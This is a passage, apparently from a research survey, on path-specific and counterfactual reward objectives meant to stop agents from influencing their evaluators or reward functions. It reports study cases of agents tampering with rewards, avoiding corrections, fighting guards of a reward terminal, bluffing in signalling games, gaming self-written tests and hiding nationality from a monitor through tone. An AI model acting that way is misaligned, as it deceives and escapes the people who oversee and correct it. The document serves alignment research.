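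The choice of baseline can make a large difference in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the reward values start out wrong and a visit to the user corrects them. A fixed-state agent judges its plans by the current reward values. Before the correction, these favour rocks, so the agent may push rocks into the goal area and later have to push them out again. Everitt and colleagues also consider a safe policy that walks to the user and stays there. Simulating this policy reveals that the user would switch the reward to diamonds, so an agent that uses it as a baseline can plan for diamonds before any correction. However, such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

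In the news-recommendation simulation, Z is a table of how much each type of user likes each type of article. The fixed-state rule uses the table from the start of training. The policy baseline simulates how the table would have changed if the recommender had picked articles at random. For the state baseline, Farquhar and colleagues assume that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly at every step, and compute the table directly. This rule is easy to write, but its accuracy depends on that assumption.

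### Replaying the same noise or drawing afresh

Proposition 1 uses the same noise ε in both runs, so each simulated evaluator receives the report in the state it would have been in after the default. The policy baseline in the table requires only a draw from the distribution of such states, so the trainer can pair the report with the state from an unrelated default run.

Statisticians who study how treatments work make the same distinction. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) contrasts Pearl's natural effect, which uses each patient's own aspirin intake, with an interventional effect, which would give each patient a random draw from the distribution of these intakes. An experiment could in principle measure the interventional effect. The two effects are equal if no variable is a recanting witness, but in tasks with several steps the robust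 state usually is one.

Suppose that half the time, the assistant discovers while writing that sources on its topic are scarce. Its report is then worth 3 points, and otherwise 8. After the default action, the evaluator would be lenient exactly when sources are scarce, and leniency adds 5 points to a weak report and none to a good one. If the actual and default runs share their noise, the report always scores 8, because the weak report always gets the extra 5 points. If the trainer instead draws the evaluator's state afresh, the weak report meets a lenient evaluator only half the time and averages 5.5, which lowers the overall average to 6.75. An alternative action that always scores 7 would therefore be worse than this one under shared noise but better under fresh draws. Saving the state after the assistant has learned about the sources would remove the difference, because both runs would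 start from that knowledge.

Neither method gives the agent a reason to influence the evaluator. Shared noise computes the defined objective exactly, but in the coin example it gives 0 or 1 depending on which program is used, while fresh draws give 1/2 with either. A trainer who doubts the simulator's noise model has a good reason to prefer fresh draws, although they sometimes pair a report with an evaluator state that would never have occurred with it.

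Shared noise also makes comparisons more precise when the two runs stay similar, because random effects common to both cancel out. To keep the runs aligned, each variable should have its own stream of random numbers. If the whole simulator uses one stream, an extra draw in one run shifts all of that run's later draws.

Matching random numbers between the real and counterfactual runs is harder with language models, which generate text by randomly sampling one token (a small unit of text) at a time. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, train a model that advises an agent partway through a task. They save the agent's history, sample 16 pieces of advice, let the agent continue after each, and use its final success as the reward. In one variant, they also let the agent continue without the advice, using the same random numbers, and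 reward the difference in success. They call this matching "positional, not semantic" because the tenth draw produces the tenth token in both runs, even though those tokens may be unrelated once the texts diverge. Sharing the numbers then reduces noise only if success in the two runs remains positively correlated. They did not measure how much of this correlation survives, and they kept final success alone as the reward.

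In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue that counterfactuals about individual tokens are often inadequate for these agents, because the action is implicit in the text, so they reason about higher-level features of the action instead. If a language model simulates the evaluator, this suggests recording a feature such as "lenient" or "strict" from the default run and imposing it in the counterfactual run, since the evaluator's exact words would make little sense as a response to a different report.

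### Two conditions on the imputed value

Farquhar and colleagues require that the imputed value of Z not depend on anything the agent's action influences. Any such dependence would reopen a path from the action through Z to the reward. It is easy to introduce one by accident. For example, a state baseline might predict the evaluator's next state from the current one. If the program reads the current state from the real run instead of the recorded one, and the agent has charmed the evaluator, the effect of that charm enters the prediction one step later. The same thing happens if the program predicts the evaluator's mood from the quality of the assistant's last report in the candidate run.

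The second condition is that the imputed value must not depend on the policy being trained. Standard convergence proofs for reinforcement learning assume a fixed reward rule, and if the imputed value depended on the policy, the rule would change whenever the policy did. Definition 5.1 does not quite meet this condition by itself, because its default run takes ā once and then follows π, so Z(ā) changes as π changes. The policy baseline meets the condition by following a separate, fixed policy for the whole default run.

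Using the agent's current policy as the default can affect which policy training selects, as well as whether it converges. Suppose the current policy always chooses Charm. The imputed evaluator is then lenient 90% of the time, whichever action the trainer is scoring. Charm gets 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 and Research gets 7 + 4.5 = 11.5, so an algorithm that compares actions still moves towards Research. But some algorithms compare whole policies, scoring each with itself as the default. A policy that always charms would score 8.5, and one that always does research would score 7 + 0.5 = 7.5. These algorithms would pick the charming policy, even though no single action earns anything by influencing the evaluator.

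### Why the incentive disappears

The proof of Proposition 1 starts from the diagram G′, which lacks the arrows from actions and from the robust state into Z. No directed path therefore leads from the decision to Z, or through Z to a reward. By the path criterion, G′ has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

Maximising the path-specific objective in the original model is the same as maximising the ordinary return in an altered model where Z follows its recorded course. The training loop therefore trains the agent to be optimal in the altered model, so we should read the agent's incentives from that model's graph, G′, rather than the original graph.

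*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives a short proof of the path criterion. An incentive exists if the return would change when Z is given the value it would have had after a different action. If no causal path leads from the decision to Z, then Z has the same value after every action, so this substitution cannot change the return. This holds for every value of the noise, not just on average.

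The criterion applies to one decision, but most tasks contain many. Carey shows that it is enough to treat all the other decisions as chance events. If the resulting diagram has no path through Z, the agent has no control incentive over Z at this decision, whatever policy it follows at the others. The trainer can therefore apply the criterion to each decision in turn without knowing how the agent will behave later.

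### Value estimates that restore the incentive

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function, which estimates the future return from each state, and score an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. This technique, called bootstrapping, saves a great deal of simulation because the program doesn't have to reach the end of a run to add up the rewards. But it can undo the counterfactual method. If the program imputes Z in the immediate reward but uses the estimated value of the real next state, the altered evaluator still affects the agent's score through that estimate.

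Suppose an assistant writes two reports for the same evaluator, whose leniency carries over from the first to the second. It uses Research for the second report and earns 12 points for it if the evaluator is lenient and 7 if not. The table shows the expected total for each choice on the first report.

| First action | Observed scores | Imputed reward, value of the real next state | Z imputed throughout |
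|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Charm | 20 | 16 | 12 |

In the middle column, Charm earns an imputed 4.5 for the first report. The next state contains a lenient evaluator nine times in ten, so its estimated value is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 7 = 11.5. Charm's total is therefore 16, which is 1 point more than Research's. Correcting only the immediate reward shrinks Charm's advantage from 5 points to 1, which is still enough for the agent to learn Charm. When Z is imputed for both reports, the second is worth 7.5 after either action, and Research is better by 3 points.

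The simplest remedy is to skip the value function and sum the imputed rewards to the end of the task, as in the loop above. A trainer who wants to bootstrap must learn the value of states in the imputed world. This is easy with the fixed-state rule, because the program looks up the value of the candidate's next robust state paired with the saved z. With a policy baseline, the future course of Z depends on the robust state in the default run, so the value function needs that state as an input too. Without it, the value estimate would have to be based on a new default run starting from the candidate's robust state, and an action could then affect the evaluator through the report.

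A theorem about a related problem supports the worry. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose actions a supervisor sometimes overrides. Some algorithms use an action for the next step to update a value estimate. If the update uses the action that actually occurred, after any override, the agent may have an incentive to reach states with fewer overrides, for example by disabling an off switch. If the update uses the action the policy itself would choose, the optimal solution in the same environment is the policy that would be best without any overrides, and this incentive is absent. Q-learning, which assumes the best available next action, also ignores overrides, but it doesn't protect Z, because it still takes the next state from the real run.

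A diagram can hide this mistake. Carey describes an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a Q-learning agent that can be drawn in two ways. If the agent's goal is the eventual reward, the diagram has a path through the next state, so the agent has an incentive to control that state. If the goal is to maximise the learned estimate at the current step, the path disappears, although the physical system is identical. A diagram used to check a path-specific agent should therefore include the process that produces the value estimates.

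Algorithms that ignore future rewards can still reward an agent for its past influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a game where cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should never cooperate. Yet a Q-learning agent that gave future rewards no weight cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. It usually repeated its previous choice but could not observe that choice, so it compared the reward for cooperating after cooperating, which was 0, with the reward for defecting after defecting, which was −0.5.

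A path-specific trainer faces the same danger if the value estimate does not take Z as an input. A policy that often charms will often face a lenient evaluator at its next decision, and the estimate may attribute the higher scores to Charm. Keeping the second term of Proposition 1 is a good defence. In Krueger and colleagues' game, if defecting is the default, subtracting the reward that defecting would earn from the same starting point gives cooperation −0.5 in either case. The subtracted term is constant across actions within a state but varies between states, and that variation misled the agent.

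Krueger and colleagues also trained groups of agents that ignored the future, regularly replacing the worst performers with copies of the best. Many of these groups learned to cooperate because the selection step favoured agents that had already benefited from their own earlier cooperation. Farquhar and colleagues apply the same kind of selection to their recommenders, so they use the imputed preferences in the selection score. A trainer who imputes Z in every update but then chooses among finished agents by their observed scores would still favour those that score well by influencing Z.

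## What did agents trained this way do?

Researchers have tried path-specific objectives in a toy navigation task, a simulated news service and two signalling games. These were the easiest conditions for the method, because the experimenters wrote each environment themselves. They knew how the delicate state would respond to every action and could compute the counterfactual reward without estimating anything.

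### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues built the navigation task to show the mechanism in its simplest form. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, taking either a long path or a short one. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
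| Long way | 1 point, and the run ends | 1 point, and the run ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the run ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, 0 points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, earning 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues also compute a corrected return, which subtracts 11 points for barging and is not used in training. The ordinary agent's corrected return is −1. The researchers concede that in a task this simple the designer could put the penalty into the reward, and any penalty above 9 points would work. The task represents cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

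The path-specific agent uses the fixed-state rule, so its calculation keeps the person where they are when the agent decides. When the person is on the path, the short way stays closed in the calculation even if the agent barges. The agent can get at most 1 point, and it takes the long way.

| Agent | What it does | Observed return | Return under the objective | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
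| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Takes the long way, or the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row sometimes barges by accident. The person is then in the river, so the agent's next calculation starts from that state and it takes the short way, as it would if the person had slipped. Farquhar and colleagues want this behaviour, because an agent should respond to changes in the delicate state but not cause them for gain. The gap between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that this agent barged in about one run in twenty. If it had kept to the long way after each accident, its corrected return would have been about 0.5.

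A trainer who chose between this clumsy agent and the careful one by observed return would keep the one that pushes people into rivers.

The careful agent's good behaviour also depends on how it breaks a tie. If it barges first and then takes the long way, the calculation gives it 0 for barging, leaves the person on the path, and then gives it 1 for the long way. The total is 1, the same as for taking the long way at once, so the objective favours neither choice unless delay reduces the reward. Delay doesn't seem to have reduced it here, since the agent with random actions sometimes wastes a step and still averages 1 under the objective.

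If the agent broke the tie by barging, it would find the person in the river at its next decision and take the short way for 10 points, as the ordinary agent does. A very small penalty for delay prevents this. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, barging first is worth 0.99 instead of 1, so the agent goes straight to the long way.

Bootstrapping from the real next state would also make the agent barge. With the person in the river, the agent can correctly expect 10 points, so barging scores 0 + 10 = 10, against 1 for the long way. Bootstrapping from the imputed next state, where the person is still on the path, lowers barging's score to 1.

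### Recommending news

The second experiment uses Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the simulation draws some users, favouring the more loyal types, and a recommender picks an article type for each. The chance of a click equals the user's current interest in that type of article. A click earns the recommender a point and makes that type of user more loyal. Users also become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. Farquhar and colleagues treat users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they think a news service may earn loyalty by being good but should not set out to shape people's tastes.

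The experiment used a population of small neural networks in 20 copies of the environment for 2,000 steps, and was repeated with 100 random seeds. Each network learned from its users' latest clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst, which can reward a network for having made its users more predictable.

Krueger and colleagues had already found that selection of this kind made recommenders become accurate sooner and change users' interests faster and further. But among recommenders with less than about 60% accuracy, those that went through selection changed users' interests less than those that did not. A small experiment may therefore find no manipulation only because its recommender is not yet good enough to benefit from changing its users.

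Farquhar and colleagues imputed users' interests in the selection score using the fixed-state rule, the policy baseline and the state baseline. All three kept users' interests closer to where they started than ordinary selection did. The policy baseline, which simulates random recommendations, did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. Context swapping, an earlier remedy that moves recommenders between environments, slowed the drift in interests at first but led to more of it in the end.

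This is good evidence that imputing the delicate state can weaken a harmful selection pressure using few resources. It is weaker evidence about agents that plan, because the experiment did not train any recommender to maximise long-run return.

### Drift without an incentive

Users' interests still drifted, but more slowly. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed its users' interests, because every article in this simulation shifts the interests of whoever sees it.

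Suppose a reader's interest is 60% in sport and 40% in politics. Each article the reader sees adds 0.003 to the share of its topic, and the two shares are then scaled back to a total of 1. A recommender that shows 100 sports articles raises the reader's interest in sport to 70%, and one that chooses 100 articles by coin flips lowers it to about 57% on average, though neither has an incentive to change the reader's interests.

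A path-specific objective does not discourage the first of these recommenders. Sport still scores best against the reader's starting interests, so the recommender shows it, which makes the reader keener on sport. A more accurate recommender repeats the favourite topic more often, and the reader's interests drift faster.

Users' interests in this simulation are not stable, which Farquhar and colleagues present as a serious limit on their method. They argue that several earlier proposals, including some for preventing reward tampering, also depend on interests being stable, though this is not stated. They regard stability as a matter of degree, to be judged case by case, because anything that can be manipulated will be harmed by some behaviour. The hard cases are those where the rewarded action is also the harmful one, for example when the articles a user finds most interesting would also radicalise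 them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using path-specific agents to study such cases.

They gave a corrected return for the barging task but could not give one for this experiment, because they do not know what a good change in someone's preferences would be. So the experiment can show that the drift shrank, but not how bad the remaining drift is.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) draw a harsher conclusion in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They take the recommender result as a sign that many real domains are unstable, and they define an incentive for influence more broadly than Farquhar and colleagues do. On their definition, an objective creates this incentive if every optimal policy changes how a person evaluates things, compared with the system doing nothing, whether the change is a means to reward or a side effect. In their example, an objective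 rewards only randomness, so the best policy is to act at random. If acting at random happens to change people, they count that as an incentive to influence them.

One simulation is weak evidence about many real domains, especially when its designers made interest grow with every article. Krueger and colleagues stress that this drift was built into the simulation. Still, anyone who uses the method has to find out whether the delicate state is stable. For an agent with an evaluator, this means checking whether good work changes the evaluator. In the running example, an assistant that always chooses Research might produce such reliable reports that the evaluator stops reading them closely.

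Some of the remaining drift may come from an incentive that the experiment left in place. In the calculation Farquhar and colleagues describe, the selection score uses imputed interests, but loyalty grows from real clicks. A recommender that strengthens its users' real interests gets more clicks, which make those users more loyal, so it serves them more often. If those users click readily, serving them more often raises its score, even though the score uses imputed interests. Removing this incentive would require loyalty to grow only from the clicks that uninfluenced users would have made.

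Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a gap of this kind changes what the system does. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three, so he drinks two. If the system is scored by Charlie's original wish, doing nothing scores −1 and making him anxious scores 0, so it makes him anxious. By his new standards, the result scores −5. The full path-specific calculation also uses the original target to work out how much he drinks. In that calculation he drinks one unit whatever the system does, so making him anxious doesn't improve the score.

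### Honesty and silence

The signalling games test the objective when the delicate state is another player's decision. In the war game of Sahbane and colleagues, a signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. The other player sees this choice and decides whether to attack, and benefits from attacking only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

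Without a safeguard, the signaller learns to always defend. When it is weak, defending is a bluff that earns 2 points, while an honest retreat would provoke an attack and earn 1. The other player knows that most signallers are strong, so it does not attack a signaller that defends. Sahbane and colleagues count the bluff as deception because the signaller intentionally causes the other player's decision, and the other player holds a false belief that the signaller does not share.

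The path-specific version removes the link from the signaller's choice to the other player's decision during training. The signaller's choice can then earn it only the 1 point for suiting its type, so it defends when strong and retreats when weak. This honest behaviour earns it an average of 2.8 points a game, slightly less than the 2.9 for bluffing, and the other player makes the right decision every time instead of 90% of the time.

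In the second game, the signaller sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and sends a message to another player, who bets on the number. The signaller usually earns points when the bet is right, but in one round in ten it can earn more if the other player bets on the next number up (or 0 if the number is 2). Without a safeguard, the signaller lies in those rounds and reports truthfully in the rest.

Here the path-specific agent learned nothing. All of its reward depended on the other player's bet, so once training ignored its influence on the bet, all messages were equally good. If it then sends messages at random, a player who trusts them bets correctly a third of the time, which is worse than with the liar (90%) or an honest signaller (100%). Sahbane and colleagues still classify the path-specific agent as non-deceptive, which fits their definition because it does not intend to cause any bet.

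In the war game, part of the legitimate reward reaches the signaller directly, so an honest agent can still earn reward when the other route is removed. In the second game, however, informing the other player and misleading it both affect the reward through the bet. A path-specific objective separates effects by route, so it cannot keep one and remove the other. The running example is like the war game, because the report's quality contributes to the score separately from the evaluator's leniency.

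Sahbane and colleagues compare the path-specific objective with shielding, which blocks unsafe behaviour by checking for it. Their shield starts from a policy known to be honest. Whenever training finds a better policy, the shield tests it for deception in every possible situation and adopts it only if it passes. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games.

This is an advantage, but the shield needs an honest policy to start from, a definition of deception precise enough for a program to apply, and a game small enough to check exhaustively. The path-specific agent needs only the causal graph and a default distribution for the other player's decision. Sahbane and colleagues note that the checking might become intractable in larger problems and that they do not know whether the method would converge to good policies there. They also assume that the other player's policy is fixed and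 that each game lasts one step, and they say the best policies are easy to work out by hand. The comparison therefore favours shielding where people can recognise the bad behaviour, but gives little evidence about cases where they cannot.

### Evidence from language models

Few larger experiments train agents on a path-specific objective. The closest larger-scale evidence comes from *MONA*, which trains Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, with a related method. This method trains each step of a task only on that step's own reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later.

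In one experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them, so it built part of its own reward process. It earned reward for writing correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write simple tests that made the second step trivial. Its observed reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the observed reward was lower and the code was better. Both models tried writing simple tests during training, but MONA gave the first step no credit for making the second one easier.

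In another experiment, the model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The data are constructed so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model passed nationality to itself through the tone of the rewritten application. It described an English applicant more doubtfully than a Welsh one with identical finances. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

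These results support the general idea that a language model will leave its reward process alone if training does not reward it for interfering, but they do not test counterfactual rewards. MONA removes every path, good or bad, from a step to later rewards, so it does not need to simulate an uninfluenced evaluator. The drawback is that the model learns to plan ahead only as far as the overseer's judgement guides it. MONA also does not address manipulation within a single step, such as telling a user what they want to hear or, in the running example, using charm.

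Williams and Carroll tried to fix their manipulative models with extra safety training and by using a second language model to filter conversations, and both remedies sometimes backfired. Their simulated users would make a more direct test. A trainer could reset these users and collect the feedback they would have given in their default state. But in some of the conversations the user reads one reply and rates it, so good advice and manipulation affect the rating through the same path, as in the second signalling game. The designer would first have to separate the part of the user's reaction that may count toward the reward from the part that may not.

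## How can an agent compute counterfactual rewards in a learned world model?

Outside such hand-written environments, a trainer usually has only recordings of past events and must fit a world model to them. The model predicts what follows a given situation and action. *Rollback* (2026) points out that a world model can return to an earlier moment and continue with a different action, which a physical environment generally cannot do.

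An agent can use the model to plan by simulating several courses of action at each step and taking the first action of the best one. Alternatively, a trainer can use the model to train a policy on many imagined runs, so that the finished policy acts without further simulation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that prediction errors distort the choice of the next action in planning, while in imagined training they spread into the policy and its value estimates.

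A program computes the reward inside the simulation, so the designer can change the calculation or the simulated world before the agent optimises anything.

### Scoring imagined futures with today's reward function

The simplest change is to score every imagined state with the reward function in force now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. At time t, the agent gives each plan π the score

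V(π) = E[R(S_{t+1}; θ_t) + … + R(S_m; θ_t)]

Here S_i is the predicted state at step i, m is the last step, θ_t is the current reward function, and E is the average over the model's predictions. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the calculation at the next step with the reward function current at that step. Rewriting the reward function does not in itself raise a plan's score, because the agent scores the predicted results with the current function.

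This is the fixed-state rule with the reward function as the delicate state. The agent needs a reward function that can score imagined states, but it doesn't need to predict how that function will change. A program can score these states, but a human evaluator can do so only if someone shows them the states or builds a model of the evaluator.

Because the reward function may change between steps, the agent may later undo what it did earlier. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, and distinguish agents that plan for it from agents that ignore it. Suppose the current reward function in the rocks-and-diamonds grid wrongly gives +1 for each step a rock spends in the goal area and −1 for each step a diamond spends there. Walking past the user corrects the function. This route is also one step shorter, so the object spends five steps in the goal area instead of four.

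| Route | What the agent ends up delivering | Score if the agent plans for the change | Score if the agent ignores the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | A diamond | −5 | 5 |
| Around the user | A rock | 4 | 4 |

The first kind of agent foresees that the correction will make it collect a diamond, which is bad under its current reward function, so it avoids the user. To plan this way, it has to predict future reward functions and reason backwards from the last decision to work out what it would do under each. The second kind plans as if it would go on collecting rocks, so it takes the shorter route, gets corrected, and delivers a diamond.

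Everitt and colleagues find the same behaviour in their own grid, where the user stands next to the agent's starting tile. However, an agent that ignores the change neither avoids the user nor seeks them out. If both routes were equally long, it might never meet the user and would keep collecting rocks.

They suggest choosing between the two based on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues matches the agent that ignores the change, because its calculation also bases later decisions on the imputed state.

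The agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no incentive to influence that function if it is private and state-based. A private function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and a state-based function scores the state of the world, not the reward function itself. If other people can read the function, the agent may want to alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. For the agent that plans for changes, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

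The current reward function can still be fooled through its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in that view. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view by visiting a certain tile, and an accurate model of its observations will predict that this earns a high reward.

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues take from Bill Hibbard, is to apply the reward function to the model's estimate of the underlying state instead of the predicted image. The reward function then has to interpret that estimate correctly, but further training can change how the model encodes its estimates. The agent may therefore gain a reason to protect its world model from updates, unless it ignores those changes too.

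### Scoring with the function a safe policy would have produced

An agent that uses today's function cannot prepare for a correction it expects, but one that uses a policy baseline can. Everitt and colleagues call this version the counterfactual reward function. In a learned model, the program also has to work out which reward functions the safe policy would have led to. For each candidate policy, it

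1. predicts the states, actions and reward-function updates that would follow;
2. uses everything in that predicted history, together with the real history so far, to infer the intended reward function θ*, the one that expresses what the user wants;
3. simulates how the user would have updated the reward function under the safe policy, given θ*; and
4. scores the states from step 1 with the functions from step 3.

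Repeating this many times and averaging gives the policy's value. Step 2 uses Bayes' rule, in which the probability of each possible θ* is proportional to

P(θ*) × P(history | θ*, actions)

The first factor is the belief before seeing any evidence, and the second says how well θ* explains what happened.

Suppose the agent thinks its user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and knows that the user always sets the reward function correctly when the agent visits. Under the safe policy, the agent goes to the user and stays there, so the simulated reward function always matches the user's wishes, giving +1 for the wanted object and −1 for the other.

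| Policy | Belief that the user wants diamonds | Expected observed reward | Expected counterfactual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set both values to +1, then deliver a rock and a diamond | Stays at 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Visit the user, then deliver the object they want | Becomes 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent could have changed the values just as easily whatever the user wanted, so the change is not evidence about θ*. One of the agent's two objects then earns +1 and the other −1. Visiting the user is worthwhile because the agent learns which object to deliver.

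A twin network shows why tampering does not, in general, increase the agent's reward. It is a causal diagram with two copies of most variables, one for what actually happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. The copies share the variables the agent cannot influence, such as the user's real wishes. The reward depends on states from the actual copy and reward functions from the counterfactual copy. No arrow leads from the agent's actions into the counterfactual copy.

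The real reward function can therefore affect the agent's reward only by giving the agent information that changes its later actions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the only incentive the agent could have to influence the real function is to make it more informative about its counterfactual version. This conclusion depends on the first design's three assumptions, that the reward functions are private, state-based, and uninformative about how the world works.

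The incentive to gather information is often welcome. In the example, it leads the agent to go to the user. But the objective doesn't limit how the agent gets the information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

The agent may also still ignore a genuine correction. Suppose it breaks a vase, and the user responds by adding a penalty for broken vases. Under the safe policy nothing breaks, so the user would never have added the penalty. The agent therefore scores its plans with a reward function that has no penalty, even if it has correctly inferred that the user minds.

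A badly chosen safe policy has the same effect. If the safe policy in the grid told the agent to stand still, the user would never correct the initial function under that policy, so the agent would go on collecting rocks even after a real correction.

Everitt and colleagues propose combining this design with the previous one. The agent would use counterfactual reward functions, but when planning it would ignore any future change to the process that produces them. If the process went wrong, the user could replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

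They see an advantage over methods that infer the user's wishes directly, which need the designer to specify how those wishes show up in the data. An agent can instead learn from experience how the reward function is updated, provided the updating works the same way under the safe policy. Their pseudo-code weakens this advantage because it still needs prior probabilities for θ* and a model of how each θ* would affect the updates. Nobody observes θ*, so the designer must supply these at least partly.

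### Editing the world in which the agent plans

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, changes the simulated world and leaves the planning algorithm alone. Each agent has two causal diagrams, one for a learning world and one for a planning world. The agent acts and records observations in the learning world. At every step, its program builds a new model, the planning world, from what it has learned, the current state and a reward function. The program finds the best policy in the planning world, and the agent takes that policy's action in the learning world. Designers usually make the planning world as accurate as possible, but here the designer deliberately makes it inaccurate.

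Holtman's main example is an agent that makes paperclips and has an input terminal through which people can send it improved reward functions. The designer splits the state of the world into the digital signal from the terminal and everything else. The agent keeps separate records of the two parts and learns a separate predictor for each.

This agent is dangerous if its planning world is accurate. It can make 10 paperclips now, or it can use the step to enter a new reward function that gives 10^10000 points at every later step. The second option scores so much higher that, by the agent's objective, even a 1% chance of success would justify fighting the people who guard the terminal.

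To remove this incentive, Holtman redirects the arrows that lead from future terminal signals to rewards so that they start from the present signal. Holtman also removes the arrows from the signals to the agent's later decisions. Both actions now lead to the same reward at the next step, so making paperclips is better by 10. This is the same kind of calculation as using today's reward function and ignoring changes to it. If someone enters a new function, the program uses it to build the next planning world, and the agent then follows the new function.

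Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a variable if replacing that variable's values with any others would leave the agent's expected reward unchanged. To achieve this using the path criterion, the designer draws the planning world, finds every path to reward through the variable, and deletes or redirects arrows until no such path is left. Deleting all the rewards would also work, but then the agent would do nothing useful, so the designer tries to cut as little as possible.

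The edit changes only the signal, not the terminal's metal and wiring, so the agent may still have an incentive to take them apart for scrap. Holtman proposes putting the real terminal far from the paperclip factory and keeping a cheaper supply of metal near the factory, relying on the learned model to reflect both facts. The designer is thus trying to meet the stability condition by arranging the real world.

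Wrong predictions about one part of the world can also distort the rest. In the edited planning world, new instructions from the terminal have no effect. A model that is accurate about people may then predict that they will try to correct the agent, fail, and attack it. Holtman reports that this happened in simulator runs for an earlier paper. The agent then acts in the real world on a plan made for a conflict that the edit created. The same can happen with any imputed evaluator whose surroundings respond to it, because the model predicts how everyone else would behave if the evaluator never changed.

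Holtman's designs are for hypothetical future systems, and the argument rests mainly on the diagrams. It shows which incentives an accurate implementation would lack, but Holtman does not test whether a present-day learned model can be divided up in this way.

### What the world model has to contain

The designs need different things from a model, and some need surprisingly little.

| Design | What the model must predict | What else the trainer needs |
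|---|---|---|
| Today's reward function, changes ignored | How the rest of the world responds to actions | A reward function that can score imagined states |
| Today's reward function, changes planned for | The same, and how the reward function will change | The same |
| Counterfactual reward function | The same, and how the function would change under the safe policy | A safe policy and a prior over what the user wants |
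| Path-specific reward with fresh draws of the evaluator's state | How the rest of the world responds to actions, and how the evaluator responds to the default | An evaluator state that the program can overwrite |
| Path-specific reward with shared noise | The same, for one and the same random situation | The same, and noise that the program can replay |

To impute the evaluator's state, the program must be able to find that state in the world model and replace it without changing anything else. This is easy for a terminal signal, which the agent logs separately, but harder for a person's mood. Many world models compress a whole scene into a list of numbers, and no particular number has to represent the evaluator. Holtman allows for planning worlds that are "almost a black box", in which only the predicted sensor readings have a known meaning. In such a world, the designer can edit the readings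 but not the state of the person they describe.

World models that describe separate objects come closer to what the trainer needs. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns text observations into a list of objects with attributes, such as a mug whose location is the table. A program computes the reward as the similarity between this list and a description of the goal. In principle, the list could also include an evaluator, with leniency as an attribute that the program overwrites.

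Their system does not do this, because it has no evaluator between the state and the reward. But the agent could still influence the reward through the goal description, which the program keeps revising based on the agent's latest observations and actions. An agent trained on this reward might learn to act in ways that make the goal easier to meet. A path-specific version would use the goal description from the default run.

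The model must also predict what would happen if the agent acted differently, and accurate past predictions do not guarantee that it can. Holtman gives the example of a model that stores which state followed each state in the log. It fits the log perfectly but ignores the action. Similarly, if an assistant has flattered only evaluators who already looked friendly, a model fitted to that log may attribute their existing leniency to the flattery. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (Yu and Inamura, 2026) therefore defines a causal world model by its predictions for actions that someone imposes from outside, rather than actions that merely appear in the data.

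Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, directly train a world model to distinguish actions whose results look alike but differ in a way that matters later, such as a push that moves an object hidden behind a screen. Their method imagines 64 action sequences from one starting point, then adjusts the model so that sequences with different outcomes have clearly different internal representations, even if the predicted images match. Success rates rose from 65% to 75% on a pushing task and from 67% to 79% in a maze. The comparison models did not receive the same outcome labels, so some of the gain may come from the labels rather than from how the method uses them.

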